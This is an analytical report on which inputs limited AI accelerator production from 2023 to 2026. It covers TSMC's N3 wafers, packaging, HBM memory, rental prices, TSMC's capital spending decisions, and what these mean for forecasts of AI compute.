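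If Patel is right, TSMC could still find extra N3 wafers for an accelerator maker in the summer of 2025 but hardly any a few months later. He says he pieced this account together from supply-chain data, and Google's shortage may have involved packaging as well as wafers. But his account matches TSMC's October 2025 call, on which managers described both wafers and packaging for AI as very tight. The wafer shortage seems to have begun in late 2025, when TSMC had too little unsold capacity left for 2026. Because logic dies are made about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, the shortage would have had little effect on deliveries until the spring of 2026.

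That leaves packaging and, for some companies, power. Patel's interviewer described the bottleneck as CoWoS "a couple years ago" and power "last year", meaning 2025, while Epoch AI's high shares for CoWoS and HBM point to packaging and memory. Power limited how soon companies could use finished accelerators, not how many the industry made. Packaging is therefore the more likely limit on supply in 2025, though this is less certain than for 2023 and 2024.

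### 2026: Nvidia, Google and Amazon all need N3

The N3 process started slowly. The first version, which entered commercial production in 2023, had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues. TSMC then introduced a cheaper version that needs fewer EUV layers. Phone and PC makers, including Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel, were the first to adopt it.

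Accelerator designers then moved to N3 almost together.

| Company | Earlier accelerator | N3 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell, on a version of N4 | Rubin |
| Google | Earlier TPUs | TPU v7, in production in 2025, then v8 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | Trainium3, with wafers entering production from early 2026 |
| AMD | MI300 | MI350; the MI400 uses N3 for some dies and N2 for its compute dies |

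Meta's own accelerator is also moving to N3, at much lower volumes. Nvidia's Vera processor, which runs alongside Rubin, uses N3 too, as do the switches that connect the GPUs and some of the chips that drive optical cables. Each new rack therefore adds to demand for several kinds of N3 chip.

According to TrendForce, as reported by the electronics trade site I-Connect007, AI chips were moving from 4- to 3-nanometre processes between late 2025 and 2026, before high-end phone and PC processors had moved to 2-nanometre ones in large numbers. Both groups were therefore using N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, at the same time. Few customers could switch foundries at short notice, because most designers choose a process one to three years ahead and Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nanometres.

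Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The estimate includes processors and networking chips for AI servers as well as accelerators. They added up expected shipments of each product, so the estimate depends on forecasts of how quickly each new design would reach volume production. Delays to Rubin, for example, would lower the 2026 share.

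The rise to 86% cuts the remaining customers' share from about 40% to 14%. The table gives the implied change in wafers between 2026 and 2027, first with N3 output unchanged and then with output 25% higher.

| | N3 output unchanged | N3 output up 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for AI chips | +43% | +79% |
| Wafers for everything else | −65% | −56% |

Even if TSMC raises its N3 output by 25%, its other customers lose more than half of their N3 wafers. Phone makers already planned to move many products to N2, and Chiam and colleagues think the N3 shortage is only speeding up that move. But Chiam and colleagues also expect the products that stay on N3 to get fewer wafers than their makers want.

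### How full the N3 lines were

Chiam and colleagues forecast that N3 utilisation would pass 100% in the second half of 2026. This is possible because a fab's stated capacity assumes a particular set of tools, a normal amount of downtime and a fixed number of steps per wafer. TSMC can exceed its stated capacity by shortening the downtime or sending wafers to another fab for some steps. A foundry has little reason to do either while it has idle lines, so if the forecast was right, it is strong evidence that wafers were scarce.

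Output was also rising quickly, though TSMC still could not meet demand. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, cited a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that N3 capacity had reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is about 133,000 a month. The methods differ, but the two figures suggest an increase of 20% to 30% in about half a year.

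At the second-quarter rate, N3 capacity is about two million wafers a year, of which AI chips would take somewhat less than 1.2 million. In 2025 the four largest accelerator designers used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers of all kinds. This comparison exaggerates the growth because the newer figure also includes processors and networking chips. Even so, AI was no longer a minor user that TSMC could supply with capacity left over from its phone business.

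TrendForce expected the world's 3-nanometre capacity to overtake its 5- and 4-nanometre capacity by the end of 2026. By 2027 it would be second only to capacity at 28 nanometres, an old process that makers of cars and appliances still use heavily. So N3 was short because demand grew faster than even this expansion, not because TSMC had neglected it in 2026.

### Who got wafers and who did not

Nvidia did best. According to Patel, it ordered N3 capacity well before Google or Amazon, placing non-cancellable orders. It has since become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have more than 70% of N3 capacity by 2027. If AI chips take 86% of N3 capacity, that leaves at most about 16% for Google, Amazon, AMD and all other AI chipmakers.

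Among the accelerator designers, Google had the most visible shortage, getting only a small part of the increase it wanted for 2026. It may have lacked wafers or, as TrendForce thought, other components. Either way, the shortage is better evidence of Google's place in the queue than of total supply, since Nvidia might have run short of wafers instead if Google had ordered first.

Patel says that TSMC was keener to supply Amazon with wafers for Graviton server processors than for Trainium accelerators, because TSMC expects steadier demand for processors, and that AMD had a similar experience. Server processors and accelerators compete for the same N3 lines, so an accelerator maker could miss out on wafers even as phone makers were giving them up.

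Phone makers were getting fewer wafers, partly because they wanted fewer. Chiam and colleagues say that AI customers clearly had priority over consumer electronics, and Patel says Apple was being squeezed "a little bit" and was talking to other foundries. If companies that need neither CoWoS nor HBM are looking for a second foundry, wafers themselves must be in short supply. But higher memory prices were also making phones more expensive. Apple, MediaTek and Qualcomm had ordered chips early in the year expecting phone sales to grow slightly, and by March there were signs that sales would instead fall by more than a tenth.

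Broadcom, Google's TPU partner, cited several constraints in the second half of 2026. Chief executive Hock Tan told analysts in September that "we can ship significantly more" than the company was forecasting, according to Millward (2026) in *Broadcom Q3 Results*. It was uncertain whether customers would have sites ready for the chips. Tan also called supply volatile and said he would raise the forecast if Broadcom could secure more of it. In October he named capital as the biggest constraint, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*.

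In November, *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028* (Liu, 2026) cited industry sources who expected these three designers of custom AI chips to compete for wafers, packaging, substrates and HBM beyond 2028. In December, EconoTimes listed wafers, CoWoS, optical components and circuit boards as constraints on Broadcom. It expected the pressure on wafers and packaging to last through 2027 and 2028.

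Broadcom's situation is unlikely to have changed much in three months. In September Tan was defending a sales forecast, for which customers' readiness mattered most. Capital limits how fast the whole industry can grow over several years. The December list covers what Broadcom would need to make more chips, and it comes from a short article with no quotations. The September remark is the most informative of the four because Tan was answering analysts who thought the forecast too low. It suggests that Broadcom had secured more chips than it was willing to count on selling, which does not fit the simple explanation that every accelerator designer was short of wafers.

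TSMC's remarks became blunter during the year. In June Wei told reporters that supply "restrictions are everywhere", including in chipmaking tools, as Wang reported. He expected the supply chain to find a balance because companies did not want to "suffer the pain for a third consecutive year". His wording implies he dated the trouble to 2025 and 2026, after the first shortage of H100s.

At a ceremony in Arizona in December, Wei joked to customers that he had no more wafers to give them. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that she could not leave the stage without asking for some, 张 reported. Wei also told customers who wanted more wafers to take it up with ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, because late tools were holding back capacity, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026). These remarks are weak evidence about what caused the shortage, because Wei was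 joking in front of customers and blaming toolmakers suited TSMC. But they agree with the rest of the evidence that wafers were still short at the end of 2026.

### What wafers and rented GPUs cost

Sohail reported that TSMC would raise N3 prices by 15%, more than the increase of over 5% that Zeng had reported in March. TSMC has not confirmed the 15% increase, which is also small compared with the increases in memory prices. Patel said in March that TSMC was not raising prices, while memory makers were likely to double or triple theirs again.

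Because of TSMC's pricing policy, that difference does not show that memory was scarcer. A better test is whether customers could get more wafers at the stated price. Google could get only slightly more, so the price was well below the level at which demand would have matched supply.

No such policy held down GPU rental prices, but they should have fallen because each new generation does several times as much work for perhaps twice the price. Patel says customers paid around $2 an hour for an H100 in 2024, against a cost of about $1.40. If buyers could get all the new GPUs they wanted, an H100 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

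Patel had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year rental contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. On his cost figure, the owner's gross margin would be about 42% at $2.40, compared with 30% at $2. These may have been the most expensive deals rather than typical ones, but Chiam and colleagues also found that prices were rising for H100s rented without a long contract. They had asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster, and all were sold out.

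Better AI models are part of the reason. Patel says an H100 can now serve more text from a newer model than it could from GPT-4, and customers will pay more for that text. A GPU that earns more can rent for more even if the number of GPUs doesn't change. But if new accelerators had been plentiful, competition would have pushed the rent back down.

A shortage of power could also have raised these prices, because a rented H100 already has electricity and a building. But a cloud company that was short of power and could get enough chips would gain by replacing its H100s with newer GPUs, which do more work per watt. Renewing an H100's rental contract for another two or three years makes more sense if replacements are hard to get. This argument isn't conclusive, since many Blackwell systems need liquid cooling and can't simply go into a building designed for H100s. But it suggests that a shortage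 of chips was at least part of the reason for high rents in early 2026.

### What the growth of shipments adds

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the accelerators companies buy each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling time of nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, a doubling time of less than five months.

A supply limit could have caused this slowdown, but so could starting from a higher level. The table shows what the two growth rates imply, assuming the industry added 1 unit of computing a quarter at the start of 2023.

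| Period | Quarterly additions at start | At end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2024 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| 2025 | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 |

The growth rate falls by more than half after 2023, but that alone is not evidence that supply tightened. The annual increase in supply is still larger every year, and growth in 2023 got a temporary boost because Nvidia was introducing the H100 just as ChatGPT brought a rush of new buyers.

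By analysts' estimates, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4 a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. That is close to the 2.5-fold growth in computing, and modest gains in computing per packaged wafer could account for the difference. TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity grew only around 25% a year. Accelerator makers got extra wafers by taking a larger share of that capacity, and newer designs delivered more computing per wafer.

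If packaging was the limit in 2024 and 2025, we would expect packaging and computing to grow together, as they did. But they would also grow together if customers' demand determined the growth, because TSMC sizes its packaging to the orders it expects. That second explanation is less likely because customers were waiting and products were sold out in those years, though the H100 queue was short in spring 2024.

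The shipment figures can't yet confirm that N3 wafers were the limit in 2026. Epoch AI's data run to the middle of that year, and Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Accelerators that shipped by then contained logic made in the spring or earlier, and most of Nvidia's were Blackwells, which are made on N5-family processes. Growth shows some signs of having slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

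If growth slows, a lack of money could be the reason. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing their orders. Tan's October remark about capital also supports this possibility. Waits would shorten and rents would fall in a slowdown caused by funding, but rents would rise in one caused by a wafer shortage. Rents were rising in March 2026, before most N3 accelerators had shipped.

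### The scarcest input in each year

The table shows which input most limited accelerator production each year. Confidence refers to whether that input was the main limit, not to whether it was in short supply at all.

| Year | Scarcest input | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | H100 buyers waited up to 11 months during a slump in phone and PC chips; a million more H100s would have needed only about 24,000 wafers; Liu named CoWoS as the shortage | High |
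| 2024 | Packaging | H100 waits fell to 8–12 weeks as CoWoS capacity grew; Nvidia expected its next, larger packages to be in short supply | Fairly high |
| 2025 | Packaging, with memory close behind; some cloud companies lacked powered buildings | Computing and CoWoS capacity grew at similar rates; most Nvidia GPUs did not use N3; TSMC could still give Google more N3 wafers in the summer | Moderate |
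| 2026 | N3 wafers for Rubin, TPUs and Trainium3; packaging for at least some other accelerators | AI took most of N3; Google could get only 5–10% more; Chiam and colleagues forecast utilisation above 100%; Wei said in July that packaging was limiting customers | Moderate for N3 designs, low for all accelerators together |

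## Whether earlier spending by TSMC would have produced more accelerators

The N3 shortage of 2026 is the best test of how much TSMC's caution reduced the supply of accelerators. Packaging was the main limit in 2023, 2024 and probably 2025, so extra N3 wafers in those years would have added few accelerators. The question is how many more accelerators TSMC's customers could have made in 2026 if it had committed another $5 billion to N3 in 2023 or 2024, which would have raised its total capex for those two years by about 8%.

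### What $5 billion would have bought

International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimated that a 3-nanometre fab making about 50,000 wafers a month costs around $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. That is $0.4 billion for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. TechPowerUp put the cost of TSMC's N3 fab in Tainan at $19.5 billion for 55,000 wafers a month, or about $0.35 billion per 1,000.

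TSMC's plans for Arizona suggest a much higher cost. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reported that TSMC would spend $40 billion there on capacity for 20,000 N5 wafers and 30,000 N3 wafers a month. Subtracting the paper's figure of $12–13 billion for N5 leaves about $0.9 billion for each 1,000 N3 wafers of monthly capacity. But the $40 billion covers all spending on the site until 2029, which is far more than the cost of building and equipping the fabs.

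If capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs $0.4 billion, an extra $5 billion buys capacity for 12,500 wafers a month, or 150,000 a year at full output. At the higher Arizona cost, it buys capacity for about 65,000 a year.

The start date matters even more than the cost, because a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. The table assumes that output rises steadily until then.

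| Spending starts | Time to build | Time to full output | Extra wafers in 2026 | Extra wafers in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2 years | 1 year | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| July 2023 | 2½ years | 1½ years | 50,000 | 137,500 |
| July 2024 | 2½ years | 1½ years | 0 | 50,000 |

To get the full benefit in 2026, TSMC would have had to start a new fab in January 2023 and build it as fast as it ever does. By the summer of 2024, it was too late for a new fab to add to supply in 2026. Of the 50,000 wafers in the middle row, only about 22,000 would have been ready in time for accelerators shipping in 2026, because logic dies are made about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships.

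TSMC could have added capacity faster by skipping the construction and putting extra N3 tools into buildings it already had under way. Patel and Ahmad say that equipment is about 80% of the initial cost of a fab, so the same $5 billion would then have bought capacity for about 15,600 wafers a month. An order placed in 2024 might have produced wafers in 2026. But TSMC wanted its new buildings for N2, so this would have meant less N2 capacity later.

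### How many accelerators a wafer makes

In a similar calculation for a different purpose, Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. They then worked out what accelerator designers could make if phone makers gave up some of those wafers.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
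| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The second row implies 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. Rounding alone makes the first row seem to imply fewer Rubins per wafer, since a fifth of 0.7 million is 0.14 million.

The figure of 6.4 Rubins per wafer is surprisingly low. Nvidia says each Rubin has two GPU dies of about the largest size a lithography machine can print, 26 by 33 millimetres. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for 30 Rubins before any losses. If 70% of dies and 98% of packages are good, as in the earlier example, a wafer should yield about 20.6 Rubins. Even if only half the dies are good, it should yield about 15. Nearly four in five dies would have to fail for die losses alone to reduce the number to 6.4.

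Chiam and colleagues don't give die areas or yields, so the gap can't be fully explained. The most likely reason is that they count all the N3 chips that go with each Rubin, including its share of the Vera processors and network switches. If these other chips took as much wafer area as the GPU dies and half of all dies failed, a wafer would provide enough chips for about 7 Rubins.

Patel's estimate that a gigawatt of Rubin servers needs 55,000 N3 wafers also supports the estimate of 6.4 Rubins per wafer. At that yield, the wafers would produce about 350,000 Rubins, each drawing 2.8 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server. At 20.6 per wafer, each would draw less than 0.9 kilowatts, which is too little for a GPU of this size. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so this shows only that the firm's figures are consistent.

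The lower number, 6.4 Rubins per wafer, is also the right one here because a Rubin cannot work without its processors and switches. The 150,000 extra wafers from a January 2023 start would support 960,000 Rubins, and the 50,000 from a July 2023 start would support 320,000. The same wafers could instead make about 2.1 million TPU v7s with the January start, or about 690,000 with the July start.

These totals are based on AI companies getting every extra wafer, but phone and processor makers were also short of N3. If AI chips got 60% of the new wafers, roughly their share of N3 in 2026, the 960,000 would fall to 576,000.

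TSMC could also have increased the supply of accelerators without building anything, by moving wafers from phones to AI. Moving a quarter of its phone wafers would have increased the supply to accelerator makers in 2026 by as much as spending $3.6 billion in January 2023. Some of this shift was likely to happen anyway as phone sales fell.

### Whether memory and packaging would have kept up

Chiam and colleagues warn that customers who got more logic wafers would quickly need more HBM. They say that 27.7 billion gigabits is nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026, so the total is about 35 billion. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, or 2,304 gigabits, so an extra 1% of that total would be enough for roughly 150,000 Rubins.

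The next table shows how many extra Rubins TSMC's spending would have produced with different amounts of extra HBM, assuming enough packaging capacity. The last column shows the effect of a much larger investment, an additional fab costing $20 billion.

| Extra HBM available | $5bn from July 2023 | $5bn from January 2023 | $20bn from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
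| 5% | 320,000 | 760,000 | 760,000 |
| 10% | 320,000 | 960,000 | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 320,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |

If the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows by 2%, the number of accelerators is the same whether TSMC spends $5 billion or $20 billion. The larger investment produces more accelerators only if memory makers also expand substantially.

Accelerator makers could probably have obtained a few per cent more HBM. If N3 wafers were the limit for Rubin, there must have been at least a little HBM to spare. Memory makers could also have switched some production from ordinary DRAM, if buyers had paid enough to make that worthwhile. Each gigabit of HBM4 displaces nearly four gigabits of ordinary DRAM, so the HBM for 960,000 Rubins would have displaced almost 9 billion gigabits. That is only about 2% of total DRAM demand by Chiam and colleagues' figures.

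But Rubin's memory is hard to make. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia wanted each HBM4 data connection to run at about 11 gigabits a second, and that memory makers were struggling to reach that speed with acceptable yields. SK Hynix and Samsung were doing better than Micron. Extra DRAM wafers would therefore have produced less usable HBM for Rubin than the simple ratio suggests.

Accelerator output could not have been 25% higher in 2026 unless memory makers had started building cleanrooms in 2023, when they were losing money and cutting production. Had they done so, an extra N3 fab could have supported almost four million more Rubins. TSMC and the memory makers were all cautious at the same time, so each gave up less by holding back than it would have if the others had expanded. An additional N3 fab would have been worth less because memory was short, and there was less need for HBM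 because N3 wafer supply was limited.

Packaging would have been easier to supply. According to 张, TSMC was mass-producing packages in 2026 five times the size of the largest printable die. About 12 packages of that size fit on a CoWoS wafer. If Rubin's packages were that large, 960,000 of them would need 80,000 CoWoS wafers a year, or about 6,700 a month. By analysts' estimates, that is about 7% of TSMC's average capacity in 2026. TSMC could have added that much in about a year, and would have had good reason to, because it sizes its packaging capacity to the number of N3 wafers it expects to make.

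If TSMC had expanded only its wafer production, the gain would have been much smaller, because packaging still limited some customers in July 2026. Extra Rubin dies could have replaced Blackwell dies on the packaging lines, giving buyers more computing power but hardly any more accelerators.

Earlier spending would have produced more accelerators, but probably not enough to end the shortage. If TSMC had spent another $5 billion in 2023, and if there had also been more packaging and 2% to 5% more HBM, 300,000 to 760,000 more Rubins could plausibly have been made from 2026 wafers. Those Rubins would have increased AI chips' use of N3 wafers that year by about 4% to 10%. Analysts on TSMC's July call assumed that demand for N3 and newer nodes exceeded supply by 30% to 50%.

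### What TSMC could have known in 2023 and 2024

In January 2023 ChatGPT was less than two months old, and phone and PC makers were cutting their orders. N3 was also an unattractive place to put more money, because its first version was late and expensive. Patel and Ahmad wrote in December 2022 that many customers had backed away from their original plans, and predicted that few besides Apple would use that version.

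They were more hopeful about the cheaper second version, N3E. They expected Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to use it eventually, and thought it could become as successful and long-lived as TSMC's 28-nanometre process. The move of AI chips to N3 was therefore predictable in 2022, but it was much harder to foresee how many chips there would be, or that nearly all the main designs would move at once.

TSMC also built more N3 capacity than these analysts had expected. Their figures imply that TSMC would have about 120,000 wafers a month worldwide, including the 30,000 planned for Arizona. According to the Commercial Times report that Sohail cited, it had 160,000 to 175,000 by the second quarter of 2026, with the Arizona fab not yet in production.

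The decision not to build more is harder to defend for 2024, when AI demand was clearly strong. By October, Nvidia had sold out of Blackwell a year ahead, and an Arete analyst said on TSMC's January 2026 call that supply for AI customers had been short since 2024. TSMC also had plenty of cash. But the visible shortage in 2024 was in packaging, and most N3 wafers still went to phones and computers. Customers were not yet short of N3, so building another N3 fab would have meant betting that AI companies would fill it in 2027.

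TSMC could have afforded to risk $5 billion on extra capacity. If the capacity had stood idle, depreciation over five years would have cost TSMC $1 billion a year, or about 1% of its 2024 revenue. If the fab had been full, TSMC would have sold about $3 billion of wafers from it a year, at $20,000 each. Even if TSMC was reasonable to turn down a $20 billion fab in 2024, it may have been too cautious in turning down a $5 billion one.

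In the first table, a new fab started in July 2024 adds nothing in 2026 and 50,000 wafers in 2027. Spending restraint in 2024 therefore reduces supply mainly from 2027 onwards, by which time Chiam and colleagues expect AI to need 86% of N3 output.

### How TSMC decides how much to build

TSMC estimates future demand in two ways. The bottom-up estimate starts with what customers say they will need. TSMC works with them at least two to three years before production, so it knows which products they are planning. The top-down estimate starts with the total size of the market, such as how much computing AI users will want. TSMC then chooses a figure based on both.

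On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said he believed what every customer told him, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC has to make its own judgement about total demand, and he admitted that this judgement might be wrong.

Suppose three accelerator designers each forecast needing 100,000 wafers, and TSMC builds capacity for its own top-down estimate of 200,000. This removes any double counting in the forecasts, but if the AI market is growing fast enough for all three to be right, a third of the demand goes unmet. The result depends on the top-down estimate, which is hardest to get right when a market is new.

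TSMC's checks on cloud companies and their data centres are useful for catching orders that customers can't use soon, but less useful for predicting demand three years ahead, which TSMC needs to know when it starts a fab.

TSMC's recent forecasts have been too low. In January 2026 it raised its forecast for AI accelerator revenue growth to a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, which implies a more than ninefold increase. By July Wei would not give a new number because it kept rising. TSMC's forecast of its total revenue for 2026 rose by 11% between January and October. If TSMC underestimated demand by 11% a year for three years, demand would end up 37% above what it had planned for. The comparison is rough, because higher prices and extra output from existing fabs also raised TSMC's revenue. But it shows how modest yearly errors could add up to a gap as large as the one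 analysts described, without TSMC refusing any particular order.

### Why TSMC used to stop expanding a node

On its April 2026 call, TSMC said that it had historically added no capacity to a node once the node reached its target. That rule made this kind of error harder to correct, because the target for N3 mattered for years after TSMC set it, even as demand changed.

The rule made sense when phone makers left a node for the next one within a few years, which freed capacity for customers who adopted new processes later. A fab added late in a node's life could have been left with few customers. TSMC also gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan, because the engineers who develop a process need to work closely with the fabs that introduce it.

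The N3 shortage did not follow this pattern because accelerator designers wanted more wafers than phone and PC makers were giving up. In April TSMC announced it was setting the rule aside.

For a $5 billion expansion in 2023 or 2024, TSMC would have had to break the rule two or three years sooner than it did. If it had kept to the rule, it would probably have spent most of a bigger budget on N2. That might have helped a little by letting phone makers leave N3 earlier. But N2 entered volume production only at the end of 2025, and it costs 40% more than N3 per wafer of capacity, according to the same consultancy's figures.

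TSMC gave no reason for the rule itself in April. It probably adopted the rule partly because it feared a half-empty fab and partly because it wanted to save land and engineers for N2. Only the first reason counts as foundry caution.

### Whether TSMC was still cautious in 2026

TSMC must have known about the demand by 2026. If it was still holding back on expansion, its decisions that year should show it.

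| Call | 2026 capex budget | Forecast revenue growth in 2026 | New N3 fabs and their start of volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56bn | close to 30% | Second Arizona fab, second half of 2027 |
| April | near $56bn | above 30% | Adds Tainan, first half of 2027, and Japan, 2028 |
| July | $60–64bn | slightly above 40% | No change |
| October | $60–64bn | about 44% | Adds another in Tainan, first half of 2028; Arizona moves up to the third quarter of 2027 |

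TSMC raised its growth forecast again in October but left its budget unchanged, Focus Taiwan reported, which suggests that it was still restraining its spending. The July budget increase was also smaller in real terms than in dollars. Wei said demand was the main reason for the increase, but that tool prices had also risen. If everything TSMC bought had become 5% more expensive, a budget 15% higher would have bought only about 9% more.

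TSMC also kept its old goal of growing revenue faster than capex, which Huang repeated in April. While TSMC said it was doing everything it could to raise supply, its cash and securities grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion at the end of September. In July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, but Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

Physical limits explain many of the same facts. A company that can't get enough tools or finish its buildings sooner will accumulate cash whether or not it is cautious. TSMC's capex was $40.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. To reach the bottom of its budget, $60 billion, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, almost 25% more than its highest quarterly spending so far that year. Raising the budget in October, with less than three months left, would have meant little.

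TSMC was also building more than it ever had, which strained its suppliers. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) reports that nearly 25 fabs were under way in October, but 张's transcript of the same call gives nearly 20, as Hou did in September.

The other evidence for physical limits is how much TSMC increased output from its existing fabs. N3 brought in 28% of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, when total revenue was much higher. If wafers made up a constant share of the total, N3 revenue rose by about 63% in nine months. Even if prices rose by 15%, output would have grown by about 40%. This comparison covers only two quarters, and the timing of deliveries may exaggerate the increase. No new N3 fab opened in that time, so the gain must have come mostly from converting N5 tools, running the lines harder and moving work between fabs.

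That 40% gain was probably larger than anything an extra $5 billion would have bought. Applied to Epoch AI's estimate of 133,000 wafers a month, it adds about 53,000, compared with 12,500 from the extra spending. TSMC might also have been able to start converting N5 tools sooner, but that would have been risky in 2025, when most of Nvidia's GPUs still used the N5 family.

Physical limits better explain the shortage in 2026, because no budget TSMC set in January could have produced a new fab by December. Its decisions about 2027 and 2028 are better evidence of its caution, and they show that it is less cautious than before but still cautious. It ended its rule on older nodes and added a second N3 fab in Tainan within six months of announcing the first. According to 张, analysts expected its capex to reach $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. If tools become easier to get and TSMC spends much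 less than that while customers are still short of wafers, restraint will be the more likely reason for the shortage.

*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources took the October call as a sign that TSMC was using its lead in technology and scale to assert its bargaining power. But TSMC's decision to build more N3 fabs and its modest price increases are hard to reconcile with a plan to keep wafers scarce.

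张 reports that TSMC was also in talks about using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk. Wei said that TSMC would have to run any such fab but left open who would own it. If the customer owned the fab, the customer would bear much of the cost of idle capacity, which would reduce TSMC's risk. Thompson wants customers to take on more risk by using Samsung or Intel, and this arrangement would let them do so without leaving TSMC.

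### What Samsung and Intel could have supplied

Neither Samsung nor Intel could have filled the gap in 2026. Rißka's *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* reports that Samsung had missed its chance to expand and Intel had postponed its expansion. Most of Samsung's fabs make memory, and its new fab in Texas was not due to deliver its first chips until 2027. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a blog post whose sources are unclear, says Intel's newest production line can make at most around 40,000 wafers a month. That would be three times what TSMC could have added for $5 billion, but Intel needs much of that capacity for its own processors.

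Accelerator designers couldn't have switched to another foundry at short notice. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says it takes about five years to choose a new foundry, learn its technology and reach volume production. He has an interest in making switching sound difficult, but even if it takes only three years, a designer who wanted Samsung or Intel wafers in 2026 would have had to commit in 2023. At that time, packaging was limiting the supply of H100s, and there seemed to be little reason to leave TSMC.

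## What limited chip supply means for forecasts of AI compute

A simple forecast of AI compute starts with money. It takes what AI companies plan to spend, divides by the price of an accelerator and gets the number they will buy. That works only while suppliers can keep up with orders. When they can't, the forecast needs a second number:

accelerators sold = min(planned spending ÷ price, what suppliers can make)

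Suppose buyers plan to spend $300 billion on accelerators that cost $30,000 each, but suppliers can make only 7 million that year. A forecast that divides spending by price gives 10 million accelerators, which is 43% too high. The other $90 billion can raise the average price to about $43,000, go unspent while orders sit in a backlog, or buy wafers that would have gone into phones. Only buying those wafers increases the number of accelerators made that year.

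Forecasters can estimate the supply of leading-edge wafers two or three years ahead, because any fab that could add much output by then is already under construction. TSMC's next N3 fabs open in 2027 and 2028 and need another year or two to reach full output. But TSMC seems to have raised N3 output by about 40% in nine months of 2026 without opening a new N3 fab, so a forecaster who counted only new fabs would have greatly underestimated supply.

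### Moving wafers to AI is a one-time gain

The amount of AI compute that a node supplies each year grows in three ways:

growth in AI compute = growth in wafer output × growth in AI's share of the wafers × growth in computing per wafer

The second factor can't add growth indefinitely, because AI's share can't exceed 100%. The table uses Chiam and colleagues' estimates of AI's share of N3 for 2026 and 2027 and, as an upper bound, a share of 100% from 2028. It also uses an assumed growth rate of 25% a year for N3 output.

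| Year | N3 output (2026 = 100) | AI's share | Wafers for AI | Increase | Gain in computing per wafer needed for 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60% | 60 | | |
| 2027 | 125 | 86% | 108 | 79% | 1.4× |
| 2028 | 156 | 100% | 156 | 45% | 1.7× |
| 2029 | 195 | 100% | 195 | 25% | 2.0× |

In 2027, moving wafers adds 43%, more than the 25% from higher output. In 2028 it can add at most another 16%, and after that nothing. The last column shows how much more computing each wafer would have to provide than the year before for compute from N3 to grow 2.5-fold a year. Quarterly additions of AI compute have grown at that rate since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It would be hard to keep doubling the computing per wafer every year on an unchanged process.

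Accelerator designers can again take wafers from other customers on N2, where phone makers are among the first buyers, but the total gain is limited. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators took about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so without new capacity they could get at most about eight times as many. If their wafer use grew 2.5-fold a year entirely through reallocation, they would reach that limit in a little over two years. A forecaster who extends the growth of 2024 to 2027 into the 2030s therefore treats a temporary gain as permanent.

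### Why the largest training runs can keep growing

A limit on total chip supply affects some buyers more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts, calls chip production constraints "significant" but judges them unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues. At those rates, the largest run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. The report says that chip production could support a run with 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. From 2023 to 2030, these figures correspond to compute growth of about 3.7-fold and 5.2-fold a year, respectively.

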